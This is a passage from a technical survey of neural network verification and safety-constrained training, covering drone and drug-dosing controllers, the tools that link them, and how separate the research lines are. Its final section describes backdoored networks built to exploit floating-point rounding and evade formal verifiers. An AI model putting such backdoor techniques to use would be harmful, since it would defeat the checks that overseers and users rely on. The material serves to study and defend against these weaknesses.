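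Local robustness and the ACAS Xu property φ2 are both special cases. For local robustness, P gives the box of images within ε of a training image, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1, and the DL2 loss for Q is max(‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ, 0). For φ2, the box covers situations where the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Q requires at least one of the other four scores to be higher than the score for "clear of conflict". DL2 multiplies the four shortfalls, so if they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the loss is only 0.002 even though the property is clearly violated.

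An ordinary MNIST classifier satisfied the robustness requirement at 0.49% of attacked points. Training with DL2 raised this share to 92.38% and lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.30% to 96.96%. Training with a fuzzy logic instead raised the share by nearly as much, but lowered accuracy to 86.27%.

### A drone modelled on a seed

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) provided a harder test. The drone is a few centimetres across and glides like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A small network steers it by shifting its centre of mass, using six measurements of the drone's speed, pitch and position. The network learned from simulations of a conventional controller. The drone should follow the line y = −x downwards and, after some initial time, stay close to it forever.

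They could not verify this goal directly, because Marabou doesn't handle differential equations and CORA, a tool that computes which states a system can reach, doesn't handle unlimited time. Instead, they checked the network alone with Vehicle and Marabou, and the moving drone over a limited time with CORA. They still had to simplify the equations and divide the starting states into small sets, because otherwise the computed range of possible states grew exponentially after a few steps. CORA also doesn't support normalised inputs, so they added the conversions to the network as extra layers. They concluded that specification-driven training improved the controllers' performance and robustness, but that the methods were limited in scope and usefulness.

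Flinkow and colleagues trained a larger controller for the same drone on four requirements. The table compares ordinary training with DL2. It gives the typical error as a percentage of the controller's output range, then the percentages of random and attacked inputs that satisfied the requirement. Ordinary training had an error of 3.0%.

| Requirement | Error with DL2 | Random inputs | Attacked inputs |
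|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the line | 5.5 | 96.9 → 100 | 34.4 → 98.4 |
| Steer moderately when near the line at a suitable pitch | 8.6 | 23.4 → 100 | 0 → 95.3 |
| Pitch up when just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly | 10.2 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 95.3 |
| Similar inputs near the line give similar outputs | 15.4 | 57.8 → 100 | 0 → 71.9 |

All of this is empirical satisfaction. The percentages are multiples of 1/64, so each probably rests on 64 test cases.

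The box format also changed the requirements, because whether the drone is far above the line depends on x and y together, and a box can't express that. Flinkow and colleagues therefore took x from a training example and limited only y. As written, the first requirement for an example at x = 40 covers every input with y ≥ −38. That includes a drone at x = 10 and y = −30, which is 20 metres below the line and should not pitch down. Marabou can handle the original condition, since it accepts linear relations between inputs. The property used in training therefore again differs from the one to verify, which is the problem Vehicle is meant to solve.

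### Vancomycert: a controller for drug doses

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections that fails to cure the patient if the dose is too low and can damage the kidneys if it is too high. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units.

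The specification concerns only overdoses. In the standard model they used, the concentration from a single dose D rises to a peak of K·D and then falls, where K depends on how quickly the patient's body absorbs and removes the drug and on the volume it spreads through. If c is the current concentration and C the highest safe one, the network must satisfy

c + K·D ≤ C.

For example, suppose each 100 mg raises the concentration by at most 2 mg per litre and the safe limit is 20 mg per litre. A patient already at 12 mg per litre may then receive at most 400 mg.

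This inequality is linear, so Marabou can check it for all inputs within the permitted ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89. The proof in Rocq extends the result to any number of doses, assuming they are far enough apart for each to peak before the next. When the network chooses a new dose, the drug already in the blood can therefore only decline, and the new dose adds at most K·D. The total stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same reasoning applies.

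Sirman and colleagues describe this as the first use of the full Vehicle pipeline, but they didn't use the specification to train the network. It learned from ordinary examples, which a simple dosing rule generated for 50 simulated patients. They didn't evaluate how well the network treats infections, and one that prescribed almost nothing would also pass verification.

The proof also depends on the patient model. K is fixed for each patient, but the kidneys remove vancomycin, so K would rise if the drug damaged them. The guarantee could then fail when the patient needs it most. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals normally give it by drip for severe infections. The published theorem adds up only the doses that the network gives, leaving out any drug already in the blood at the start. This gap looks easy to close, because the inequality already holds for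 any current concentration up to the limit. Finally, Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without a proof it can check.

### Sharing the property or sharing the network

CAISAR, a platform from France's atomic energy commission, also has a high-level specification language. It translates one specification into queries for many verifiers and lets them work together, whereas Vehicle relies on Marabou. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, CAISAR doesn't support training or bridge the embedding gap.

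*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework inside the proof assistant Lean 4, starts from the network instead. The user defines a network in a PyTorch-like style, and TorchLean converts it into a graph of basic operations with an exact mathematical meaning. It uses this graph to run and train the network, compute IBP and CROWN bounds, and check certificates from outside verifiers. George and colleagues proved that the training code computes the correct derivatives for supported graphs. Their proofs don't cover the fast code for graphics processors.

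| Tool | What the user writes once | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| CAISAR | The property | Many verifiers |
| Vehicle | The property | Training, one verifier, four proof assistants |
| TorchLean | The network | Execution, training, bounds and proofs in Lean |

Cordeiro and colleagues had complained that the property and the network were each duplicated. Vehicle addresses the duplication of the property, and TorchLean that of the network. An engineer who used only Vehicle could still deploy a network that differs from the file Marabou checked, and one who used only TorchLean would still have to ensure that the training objective matches the theorem.

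### When retraining does not help

The loop of training, verifying and retraining is often called the continuous verification cycle. Using the same specification throughout ensures that each round trains and checks the network against the right property, but not that the network will ever satisfy it. Daggitt and colleagues state that training with a differentiable logic does not guarantee this, and that obtaining such a guarantee is still an open problem.

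The cycle of training and verification may never end. For example, with a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.04, training left the two-weight network at f(1) = 0.904, above its ceiling. The verifier would return x = 1 as a counterexample, and retraining would produce the same weights unless the user raised the coefficient.

Certified training would give the cycle a stronger signal, but Vehicle's 2026 tutorial still describes only training on inputs found by search. Cordeiro and colleagues note that certified methods usually support few kinds of property, and that fitting them into larger pipelines is still an open problem. The car shows one difficulty. With the ideal controller, c always cancels 2s₂ − s₁ exactly, but IBP bounds the two separately. Each ranges from −9.75 to 9.75, so the bound on their sum is 19.5 instead of 0. Even if IBP bounded c perfectly, we would have to cut each reading's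 range into 16 pieces, giving 256 boxes, to bring the bound below 1.25. CROWN-style bounds track how c depends on the readings and should need far fewer boxes.

Vehicle is also limited to what Marabou can verify. It rejects nonlinear conditions and formulas that mix "for all" with "there exists", though it reports which part of the specification caused the problem. VNN-LIB 2.0 includes a standard way to call verifiers, which should make it easier to connect Vehicle to other verifiers.

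Network size is a less clear-cut limit. Sirman and colleagues cite a figure of 68 million nodes for Marabou, but the number of nodes a verifier can load is a poor guide to what it can prove. Vehicle's tutorial uses a network with only an input layer and an output layer to classify Fashion-MNIST images. At the smallest radius tested, Vehicle verified robustness for 413 of 500 images. As the radius grew, the number fell to 149, then 19, then none.

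## How separate the lines of work are

Vehicle combines training, verification and proofs about the whole system, but it doesn't use certified training, shields or Seldonian tests. Those methods come from researchers who started from different problems, publish in different places and often use different words for similar ideas.

### Different starting points

Formal verification is much older than its use on neural networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces it to work on program logic in the late 1960s, with earlier work by Alan Turing in the 1940s. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella verified a small neural network in 2010, and Reluplex followed in 2017. Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic, also to reason about programs. Roboticists were using it to plan routes by 2005, and reinforcement learning researchers adopted it later.

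Research on robustness started with attackers, who in the early 2000s were spammers trying to get past filters. It grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture can change the label a network gives it. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic, instead wanted networks to learn from background knowledge as well as examples. Flinkow and colleagues list several such systems from 2016 to 2018, before DL2.

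The table gives one landmark paper for each of six lines. (The years are those of the conference or journal, so some differ from the preprint dates given earlier.)

| Line | Starting problem | Landmark | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | Adversarial examples | Gowal and colleagues, ICCV 2019 | Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Differentiable logics | Logical background knowledge | DL2, ICML 2019 | Share of test cases that satisfy a formula |
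| Certificates for controllers | Proofs of stability | Neural Lyapunov Control, NeurIPS 2019 | Size of the proved region for a pendulum or drone |
| Shields | Tasks and dangers that unfold over time | Alshiekh and colleagues, AAAI 2018 | Reward and violations in a simulated world |
| Provable repair | Software correctness | Sotoudeh and Thakur, PLDI 2021 | Accuracy lost by the repair |
| Seldonian algorithms | Unfair or harmful behaviour | Thomas and colleagues, *Science* 2019 | How often the algorithm returns an unacceptable model |

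These papers all appeared at different venues: ICCV (computer vision), ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning), AAAI (AI in general), and PLDI (programming languages). Verification also has two competitions. VNN-COMP mainly covers single runs of a network, while a category of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying physical systems, covers networks in a closed loop.

The lines of work also inherited different standards of evidence. Urban and Miné take as their model aircraft software, for which a certification authority has to accept the evidence. Since the 2010s the authorities have accepted formal proofs in place of some tests, but a proof about source code doesn't count for the program on the aircraft unless the compiler is certified too. Someone with that background will not be convinced that a network is safe because it held up against attacks on 10,000 test images, while a machine learning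 researcher may be unimpressed by a proof about a network with 300 ReLUs.

### Similar ideas, different words

| Idea | Terms in use |
|---|---|
| What the network must do | "Property" in network verification, "constraint" in neuro-symbolic AI and constrained learning, "specification" or "objective" in reinforcement learning from temporal logic |
| A proof that it does so | "Certified" for image classifiers, "verified" for ACAS Xu, "provable" in repair |
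| Retraining on violations | "Adversarial training" for classifiers, "counterexample-guided synthesis" for controllers, "continuous verification" for Vehicle |

Cordeiro and colleagues deliberately write "property" rather than "specification" when they describe current methods because, in their view, "specification" implies a general language for writing requirements, which most of these methods lack.

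It is more confusing when one word has several meanings.

| Word | Meanings |
|---|---|
| Robustness | For a classifier, nearby inputs get the same label. In signal temporal logic, it is a number that shows by how much a behaviour satisfies or violates a formula. |
| Certificate | For an image, a proof that no allowed change alters its label. In control, a function such as V or B. For a verifier, a record of the proof that a separate program can check. In aviation, "certification" is an authority's approval. |
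| Safe | In control, the system never enters a forbidden state. For a Seldonian algorithm, the chance of returning an unacceptable model is at most δ. |
| Fair | In provable repair, similar people get the same decision. In the student-grades experiment, average errors for men and women are close. |

The two meanings of "robustness" can give different numbers for the same network and input. Take the two-weight network with weights (2, 0), so that f(x) = 2x, and the ceiling f(x) ≤ 0.8. At x = 0.3 the output is 0.6, so the robustness in the temporal-logic sense is 0.2, the distance from the output to the ceiling. In work on classifiers, robustness is how far the input can move before the requirement fails. Here that is 0.1, because the output passes 0.8 once x exceeds 0.4.

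### A small check of reference lists

If the lines of work were closely connected, a broad overview from one should cite landmark works from the others. The table shows which of five landmarks appear in the reference lists of four such overviews.

| Document | Gowal's IBP | DL2 | Shields | Neural Lyapunov Control | Provable repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and Miné, formal methods, 2021 | no | no | no | no | no |
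| Cordeiro and colleagues, programming languages, 2025 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| *Science of Safe AI*, workshop across fields, 2025 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Manganaris and colleagues, robotics, 2025 | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The fifth document, a February 2026 systematic review by Newcomb and Ochoa in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, cites none of the five. Together, the five documents contain four of a possible 25 citations. The Seldonian paper is also missing from the reference lists of Urban and Miné, Cordeiro and colleagues, the workshop report, and Newcomb and Ochoa.

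This check probably overstates the separation. A paper can cover a line of work without citing its landmark paper. Urban and Miné cite CROWN-IBP and another method for certified training, Newcomb and Ochoa describe a study of shields, and the workshop report mentions both interval bound propagation and shielding without citing anyone for them. Some omissions have simple explanations. The repair paper came out in the same year as Urban and Miné's review, Cordeiro and colleagues state that theirs is not a survey, and Newcomb and Ochoa only reviewed studies from 2020 onwards. The sample is also tiny and leans towards formal methods. It includes no survey by specialists in certified training, neuro-symbolic AI, control theory or fairness, who might cite more widely.

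The reviews' statements about the field are better evidence than their citations. In 2021 Urban and Miné wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had explored training for goals beyond robustness. DL2 had done so two years earlier. By then Chang and colleagues had also trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions, and ART had trained ACAS Xu networks on sound bounds for safety properties. DL2's lack of proofs would not put it outside the review's scope, because the review covers adversarial training, which also provides none.

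Newcomb and Ochoa made the same omission five years later. They found that nearly all the work they reviewed applies formal methods only after training, and they recommended loops of training and verification as future work. Neural Lyapunov Control, ART and Ouroboros already used such loops.

Newcomb and Ochoa's search method helps to explain this. They screened 916 papers from four digital libraries and kept 46. Those libraries don't hold the main proceedings of NeurIPS or ICML. The search also required terms such as "testing" and "safety-critical", and they removed any article that didn't explicitly mention "formal methods" or "formal verification". A paper on "certified training" could easily fail these conditions. The review is the closest thing to a bibliometric study of the field. Its conference papers are scattered across 26 conferences, and no journal supplied more than one article.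 Newcomb and Ochoa call the research "fragmented", but they counted papers and venues, not citations between groups, so their figures can't show whether the groups read each other's work.

### Two pipelines or four communities

Cordeiro and colleagues' diagram of two parallel pipelines is the most detailed published diagnosis of this separation. In the training pipeline, developers state a property informally and optimise the network for it, usually with some form of adversarial training. In the verification pipeline, a tool such as Marabou checks a VNN-LIB query against an ONNX file. Both groups assume that a network can in theory be trained for the property that the verifier will check, but their tools don't ensure that the two properties are the same. The diagram uses different lines for established, experimental and desired connections, and it shows the connection between the two versions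 of the property as only desired.

One explanation for the divide is that people have long used machine learning when they have data but no algorithm, and ordinary programming when they have an algorithm. Robustness doesn't fit this division, because it is a precise requirement that no dataset contains.

They also compare tools on five features: exact semantics, a link between real-world quantities and network inputs, attention to how networks run on real computers, checkable proofs, and support for training. No existing tool has all five. Vehicle has three, Marabou has two, and α,β-CROWN has none. α,β-CROWN has repeatedly won VNN-COMP, which a team can do without working on any of these features.

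The diagram has no place for shields or statistical guarantees, and Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that controllers would require changes to several of its parts. They add that work on formalising neural networks in proof assistants has mostly developed separately from the verification pipeline.

*Science of Safe AI* divides the field differently, into four communities: human-AI interaction, machine learning theory, foundation models (large general-purpose models), and formal methods. Network verification, temporal logic and much of the work on controllers would all fall under formal methods here, so the number of communities depends on how broadly each one is defined. The paper came out of a one-day workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. The participants had no single definition of safety. Some meant that a system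 stays out of bad states, others that it withstands attackers, and others that people can understand and rely on it. They asked for shared competitions and benchmarks to help the communities exchange ideas.

Both accounts come from people with a reason to stress the gaps. Cordeiro's co-authors include developers of Vehicle and CAISAR, tools meant to close those gaps, and the workshop report argues for public funding of work across disciplines. The gaps are real, but neither group measured them.

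### People, tools and methods that cross

Many researchers work in more than one line. Marc Fischer and Martin Vechev co-wrote both DL2 and the paper that introduced SABR. Huan Zhang led the work on CROWN-IBP for image classifiers and later co-wrote CT-BaB for controllers. Alessandro Abate helped create the certificate tool FOSSIL, the reinforcement learning method DeepLTL and the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. Taylor Johnson, one of Cordeiro's co-authors, co-wrote reports on both VNN-COMP and ARCH-COMP.

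Lines of work can stay separate even when they share authors. The differentiable logic DL2 and the certified training method SABR share two authors, yet in 2025 Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan still described combining the two approaches as a next step.

Tools have done more to connect the lines, and α,β-CROWN is the best example. Li and colleagues explain that it answers one general question: is F(x) positive for every x in a box? F can be any function built from supported operations, and need not be a single network. This covers several of the requirements seen so far:

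- For a classifier, F is the correct label's score minus another label's score.
- For an output that must stay below 0.8, F(x) = 0.8 − f(x).
- For a Lyapunov function, F(x) = V(x) − V(x_next), with a small tolerance near the equilibrium.

According to Li and colleagues, moving from a Lyapunov condition to another property usually requires changing a few lines of code. Earlier methods for controllers often relied on the structure of one kind of certificate, which made them hard to reuse, or on general solvers that couldn't use GPUs efficiently.

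Interval bound propagation (IBP) has spread in the same way. Researchers developed IBP training for image classifiers, and others have since used IBP to repair unfair networks, keep updates inside a safe region of weights, and bound the generalization gap. The lines of work also share ideas. Marra and colleagues, who come from neuro-symbolic AI, discuss shields, certification and logical losses together, and Capucci and colleagues describe property-driven training as one form of repair or synthesis.

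Some of these lines of work are more closely linked than others. Certified training, verification and control now share tools and authors, so they are no longer separate fields. Reinforcement learning from temporal logic is connected to them more loosely, mostly through surveys and a few researchers. Seldonian algorithms seem the most isolated. Chittepu and colleagues combined them with constrained learning, but both are statistical methods, and there is little sign of a similar link to network verification.

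### Sensible specialisation or wasted effort

There are good reasons to specialise. Splitting the input range into boxes works for a drone's controller with six or eight inputs but not for an image, which has far too many. Different properties also need different checks, since a verifier can't compare average errors for men and women and a held-out test can't prove that a drone will never crash. Adopting a common format too early also causes problems, as happened with the first version of VNN-LIB.

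Some duplication also occurs within a single line of work. Yang et al. and Alur et al. both study learning from temporal logic, and they independently proved closely related limits on it. Within the line on differentiable logics, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* describes the existing logics as very different from one another and hard to compare.

The loop of searching for violations and retraining on them has at least three names, but that alone doesn't show that anybody wasted time reinventing it. Counterexample-guided synthesis was an established technique for writing programs before anyone used it on controllers, and borrowing it was sensible. The two reviews that overlooked existing work are better evidence that the separation does harm, because readers who trust them may set out to build something that already exists.

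The clearest drawback of this separation is that results from different lines can't be compared, even when the requirement is the same. Flinkow and colleagues tested QLL against other logics but not against certified training. One of their requirements was ordinary robustness on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, and Marabou verified 46.0% of the test cases after QLL training. Mao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3, which is harder, and for 95.5% of the test digits at least one of their six classifiers could be certified. The comparison is unfair to QLL, because Mao and colleagues used a larger network and a different verifier, and their figure pools six classifiers. Still, the gap is large enough that anyone choosing a training method for this requirement would want to see both on the same network. IBP already handles this requirement, so the experiment would need no new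 theory.

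## What a unified treatment would have to reconcile

One experiment could show whether QLL or IBP works better for robustness on MNIST, because both constrain the same network in the same way. Most pairs of methods are harder to compare, since they differ in what they constrain, which inputs they cover, when they apply the specification and what they guarantee.

| Object | Method | Inputs covered | When the specification applies | Guarantee |
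|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Verification of ACAS Xu | Every input in a box | After training | Proof about single runs |
| Network | Certified training | A box around each image | During training, and again when a verifier checks | Proof for each certified test image |
| Network | Differentiable logics | Points that a search finds | During training | None until a verifier succeeds |
| Network | Provable repair | Chosen points and regions | After training | Proof for those points and regions |
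| Single output | Output layers such as HardNet | Every input | Each time the network runs | The output satisfies the constraint |
| Single output | Prose rules for language models | Prompts used in training | During training | None; graders estimate compliance |
| Closed loop | Lyapunov and barrier functions | Every state in a region | During or after training | Stability or safety, if the model of the system is right |
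| Closed loop | Shields | Every state of an abstraction | Before each action | Safety, if the abstraction and sensors are right |
| Closed loop | Rewards from temporal logic | Situations the agent meets | During training | Usually none for the current policy |
| Learning algorithm | Seldonian algorithms | Random inputs from one source | Before the algorithm returns a model | Limit on the chance of returning an unacceptable model |
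| Produced artefact | Programs with machine-checked proofs | Every permitted input to the program | After a language model writes the program | Proof about that program only |

A guarantee about one kind of object, such as a network, doesn't automatically carry over to another, such as the system that contains it. The ACAS Xu networks passed most of their checks, but aircraft in the closed loop still came too close to each other. Vehicle bridges the embedding gap for a network inside a larger program, but someone still has to supply the argument that connects the network's guarantee to the program's.

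### From tested images to new ones

An engineer usually wants a network to behave well on every input it will meet in use. Cordeiro and colleagues note that for most tasks nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set, so people use small regions around known examples instead. For instance, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy of 64.41% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 means that, for 6,441 of the 10,000 test images, there is a proof that the network correctly classifies every picture within that radius of the image. These proofs don't cover new photographs that fall outside those regions.

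A statement about new photographs has to put the "for all" inside a probability:

Pr over (x, y) of [ for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f gives x′ the label y ] ≥ p.

A verifier proves or disproves the part in brackets for one image, and the test set is used to estimate the probability. With 10,000 independent images, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the new photographs come from the same source as the test images and that nobody used the test images to choose the network. If the camera changes, all 6,441 proofs remain valid, but the estimate may be wrong. The second assumption often fails in this field because researchers have tended to choose their settings using the test images.

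One could avoid the estimate by certifying each photograph as it arrives. A complete verifier may take up to 1,000 seconds to do that, while Lipschitz-based certification takes milliseconds (Murray, 2026, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*). The method computes a number L that limits how fast the difference between two of the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the highest score beats every other score by more than L·ε, no change of size ε can alter the label, though the label may still be wrong.

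Randomised smoothing adds a further probability. It labels many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common label, and calculates a radius within which that label is stable. Because the noise is sampled randomly, each certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. At 99.9% confidence, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be false on average. A table that lists smoothing next to IBP should include this error rate, which a sound IBP proof does not have.

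### Three numbers for one requirement

A training loss should measure how far a network is from satisfying its specification. For the ceiling f(x) ≤ 0.8 on the two-weight network, the available losses give different results. The table compares the weights (1, 0.5), which satisfy the ceiling everywhere, with (−1, −4), which violate it near x = 1. PGD starts at x = 0.3 and searches for inputs that increase f.

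| Measure | Weights (1, 0.5) | Weights (−1, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| True largest value of f(x) − 0.8 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| Search loss (excess at the point PGD found) | 0 | 0 |
| QLL loss at the point PGD found | −0.05 | −0.8 |
| QLL loss for x = 0, 0.5 and 1 together, p = 5 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| IBP excess over the whole range | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The search loss is zero for both networks, so it misses the violation. The IBP excess is positive for both, so it also penalises the network that satisfies the ceiling. The QLL loss at the point PGD found is lower for the network that violates the ceiling. Evaluating QLL at the three points that decide the ceiling ranks the networks correctly, but the soft "and" makes the value for (1, 0.5) slightly positive even though the ceiling holds.

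The search and the bound are easy to reconcile because the true excess always lies between them. A tool can report both and split the input range until they agree on whether there is a violation. For (1, 0.5), splitting at 0.8 and 0.9 lowers the bound to zero. For (−1, −4), splitting at 0.5 is enough, because PGD started anywhere above 0.5 moves to x = 1 and finds the violation. Many complete verifiers already work roughly like this.

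A logical loss has no fixed place in that ordering. QLL's adequacy theorem gives each value a logical meaning at a fixed input, but it does not cover a range of inputs. Capucci and colleagues still have good reason to want degrees of satisfaction, because two networks whose outputs peak at 0.799 and 0.801 behave almost identically even though one passes and the other fails. Gradient descent needs a measure that treats them as similar, while someone deciding whether to approve the network needs the threshold. A unified account would have to offer both, with a theorem that connects them over a region of inputs. Nobody has proved such a theorem for the losses that people train with.

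### Richer requirements, fewer tools

Monotonicity shows how quickly a slightly richer requirement can defeat a method. For the two-weight network, it says

for all x₁ ≤ x₂ in [0, 1], f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂).

With weights (1, 0.5) this is true. But certified training with boxes would have to consider every pair in [0, 1] × [0, 1], including x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where f(x₁) exceeds f(x₂) by 0.75. No bound over that box can prove the property, however tight, because the box contains pairs that the specification doesn't cover. Splitting the box can't complete the proof either, because every small box along the line x₁ = x₂ still contains pairs in the wrong order.

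A verifier that accepts linear relations between inputs can handle the condition x₁ ≤ x₂ directly, but it has to analyze two copies of the network. With n ReLUs in each, there are up to 2²ⁿ on-off patterns instead of 2ⁿ. The easiest method is to prove that the slope is never negative, as Ouroboros did for its storage predictor. This proof needs only one copy of the network and one input box, but a person had to notice that the two requirements are equivalent.

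Robustness has the same difficulty. Global robustness, meaning that no small change to any input alters its label, is impossible for a classifier that uses more than one label, because the label has to change somewhere between a cat and a dog. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a weaker requirement, confidence-based robustness, which allows such changes near the boundary between labels. This is more sensible but complicates both specification and verification.

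No learning algorithm with a fixed sample limit works in every environment for requirements such as "visit both offices forever", and no checker exists for a rule such as "be honest". A single language could express many of these requirements, but it wouldn't make them equally easy to enforce.

A unified treatment could track the effect of replacing a requirement with a simpler one. If the new version covers more inputs than the original, a proof of it also proves the original, but training may reduce accuracy to meet the requirement on inputs that don't matter. This happened with the gliding drone, where using a box-shaped set of inputs forced the controller to pitch down in places where it shouldn't. If the new version covers fewer inputs, proving it no longer establishes the original requirement. With current training code, users generally have to work out for themselves which of these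 has happened.

### Proofs, statistics and shields in one system

Suppose the car in a crosswind gets its position from a camera and a second neural network. Vehicle's proof guarantees that the car stays on the road if every reading is within 0.25 metres of the true position. Nobody can prove that readings from camera images meet this limit, but we can test them. If 3,000 random frames from separate drives all meet the limit, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of frames break it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) discusses this pattern under the name "perception contracts", in which a proof about the closed loop assumes a limit on the vision system's error.

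The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of a bad reading during a 100-step drive is at most 100 · 0.1% = 10%. The combined claim is that, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of such drives stay on the road. For a 1,000-step drive, the limit is 100%, so the claim no longer guarantees that any drives stay on the road.

The claim also requires that the frames come from drives with the same controller, because a different controller takes the car to different places, where the camera records different images. The proof contributes less than one might expect, since twenty-nine complete drives without leaving the road would support the same 90% claim without it, and those drives contain only 2,900 frames.

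Adding up the chances of error at each step is often too pessimistic. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that choosing the error limits for the whole trajectory together gives much tighter results. Loose limits widen the computed range of possible states at every step.

Proofs are more useful when they eliminate the need to test some conditions. The main example in *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar when the car in front is wide enough, and the laser when there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If two readings are within a given error of the true distance, the median must be too, so perception is provably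 accurate whenever the car in front is wide enough and there is no rain or snow. All the simulated tests can then be run under other conditions.

For example, if the easy conditions make up 60% of encounters and tests show a success rate of at least 90% in the rest, the overall rate is at least 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 96%. Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees this way for the braking system and a drone than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computation. When one component changes, engineers need to repeat only the work on that component. The result still depends on the sensor guarantees and on a simulator that generates each kind of encounter as often as it occurs in real traffic.

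Shields are harder to add. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes a network return a set of possible answers. For new inputs from the same source as the calibration data, the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The shield permits only actions that would be acceptable from every position in the set.

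They first proved a theorem for perfect perception. If the shield rejects every action whose estimated risk exceeds λ, and the aircraft always has some permitted action, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

At λ = 0.1, the strictest value in the experiments, the limit over 30 steps is 96%. To bring it below 3%, λ would have to be about 0.001.

The paper has no such theorem for the camera case, even for a single step. The calibration images come from an aircraft without the shield. Once the shield changes its actions, the aircraft visits different positions, so the 95% guarantee may no longer hold. The paper suggests collecting new images with the shield in place and calibrating again, but leaves the proof to future work. In simulation, requiring more confidence from the camera network made failures rarer, but it also made the sets larger, so the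 shield more often had no action left to permit. At 95%, the aircraft completed more runs than with a shield that ignored perception errors, but at 99% and above it completed fewer because it got stuck so often.

A shield can also invalidate a proof about the controller. In the system x_next = 1.5x + u, the controller u = −x provably brings x to zero from any starting point between −1 and 1. Suppose a shield protects the motor by limiting u to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. From x = 1, the next state is then 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the system stays there. The stability proof no longer applies because the shield changes the controller's actions. One would have to prove stability for the controller and shield together.

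### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Most verifiers assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a proof for an ordinary trained network. They took test images that the complete verifier MIPVerify had declared robust and dimmed each one until the verifier barely accepted it. They then used the verifier to find the worst image within the allowed changes, and added tiny random changes to try to make the implemented network mislabel it. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five standard implementations, and the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The most vulnerable implementation used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. The attack succeeded there on 7 of 32 digit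 images and 25 of 32 CIFAR-10 images.

These images were all at the edge of what the verifier would accept. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, did not certify any of the dimmed digits. Loose bounds can therefore give some accidental protection, and Murray tested the extent of this protection for Lipschitz-based certificates. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search for violations at the usual radii did not refute any test image's certificate. Rounding seems to matter rarely for a network that nobody has tampered with, unless the input is almost at the boundary.

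Rounding error matters a great deal if an attacker supplies the weights. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the differences between scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 test digits. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network labelled differently. The same attack refuted 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

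Szász and colleagues built backdoored networks whose accuracy depends on how the arithmetic is carried out. One labels 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run on a graphics processor, labels 98.11% correctly when it receives them ten at a time but only 0.11% when it receives them one at a time, because the processor adds the numbers in a different order. The tested verifiers caught the second network but all missed the first. A proof over the real numbers is therefore weak evidence about a network from an untrusted source.

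There are several remedies, each with its own conditions:

- Follow the hardware. IBP is sound for the deployed network if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions. Szász and colleagues point out that this requires a predictable machine, and many graphics processors are not.
- Bound the rounding. Murray's new certifier computes how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the region and demands that much extra margin. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and lost few valid ones except on CIFAR-10.
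- Remove the rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to coarse steps, so that a final rounding step can eliminate the error. The float-exactness theorem in *Spec2Weights* achieves something similar for small written networks.
- Verify the program itself. This is the most faithful approach, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, found that the tools are not ready. On 912 test programs, eight leading software verifiers gave a correct answer 11% of the time on average and a wrong one 3% of the time.

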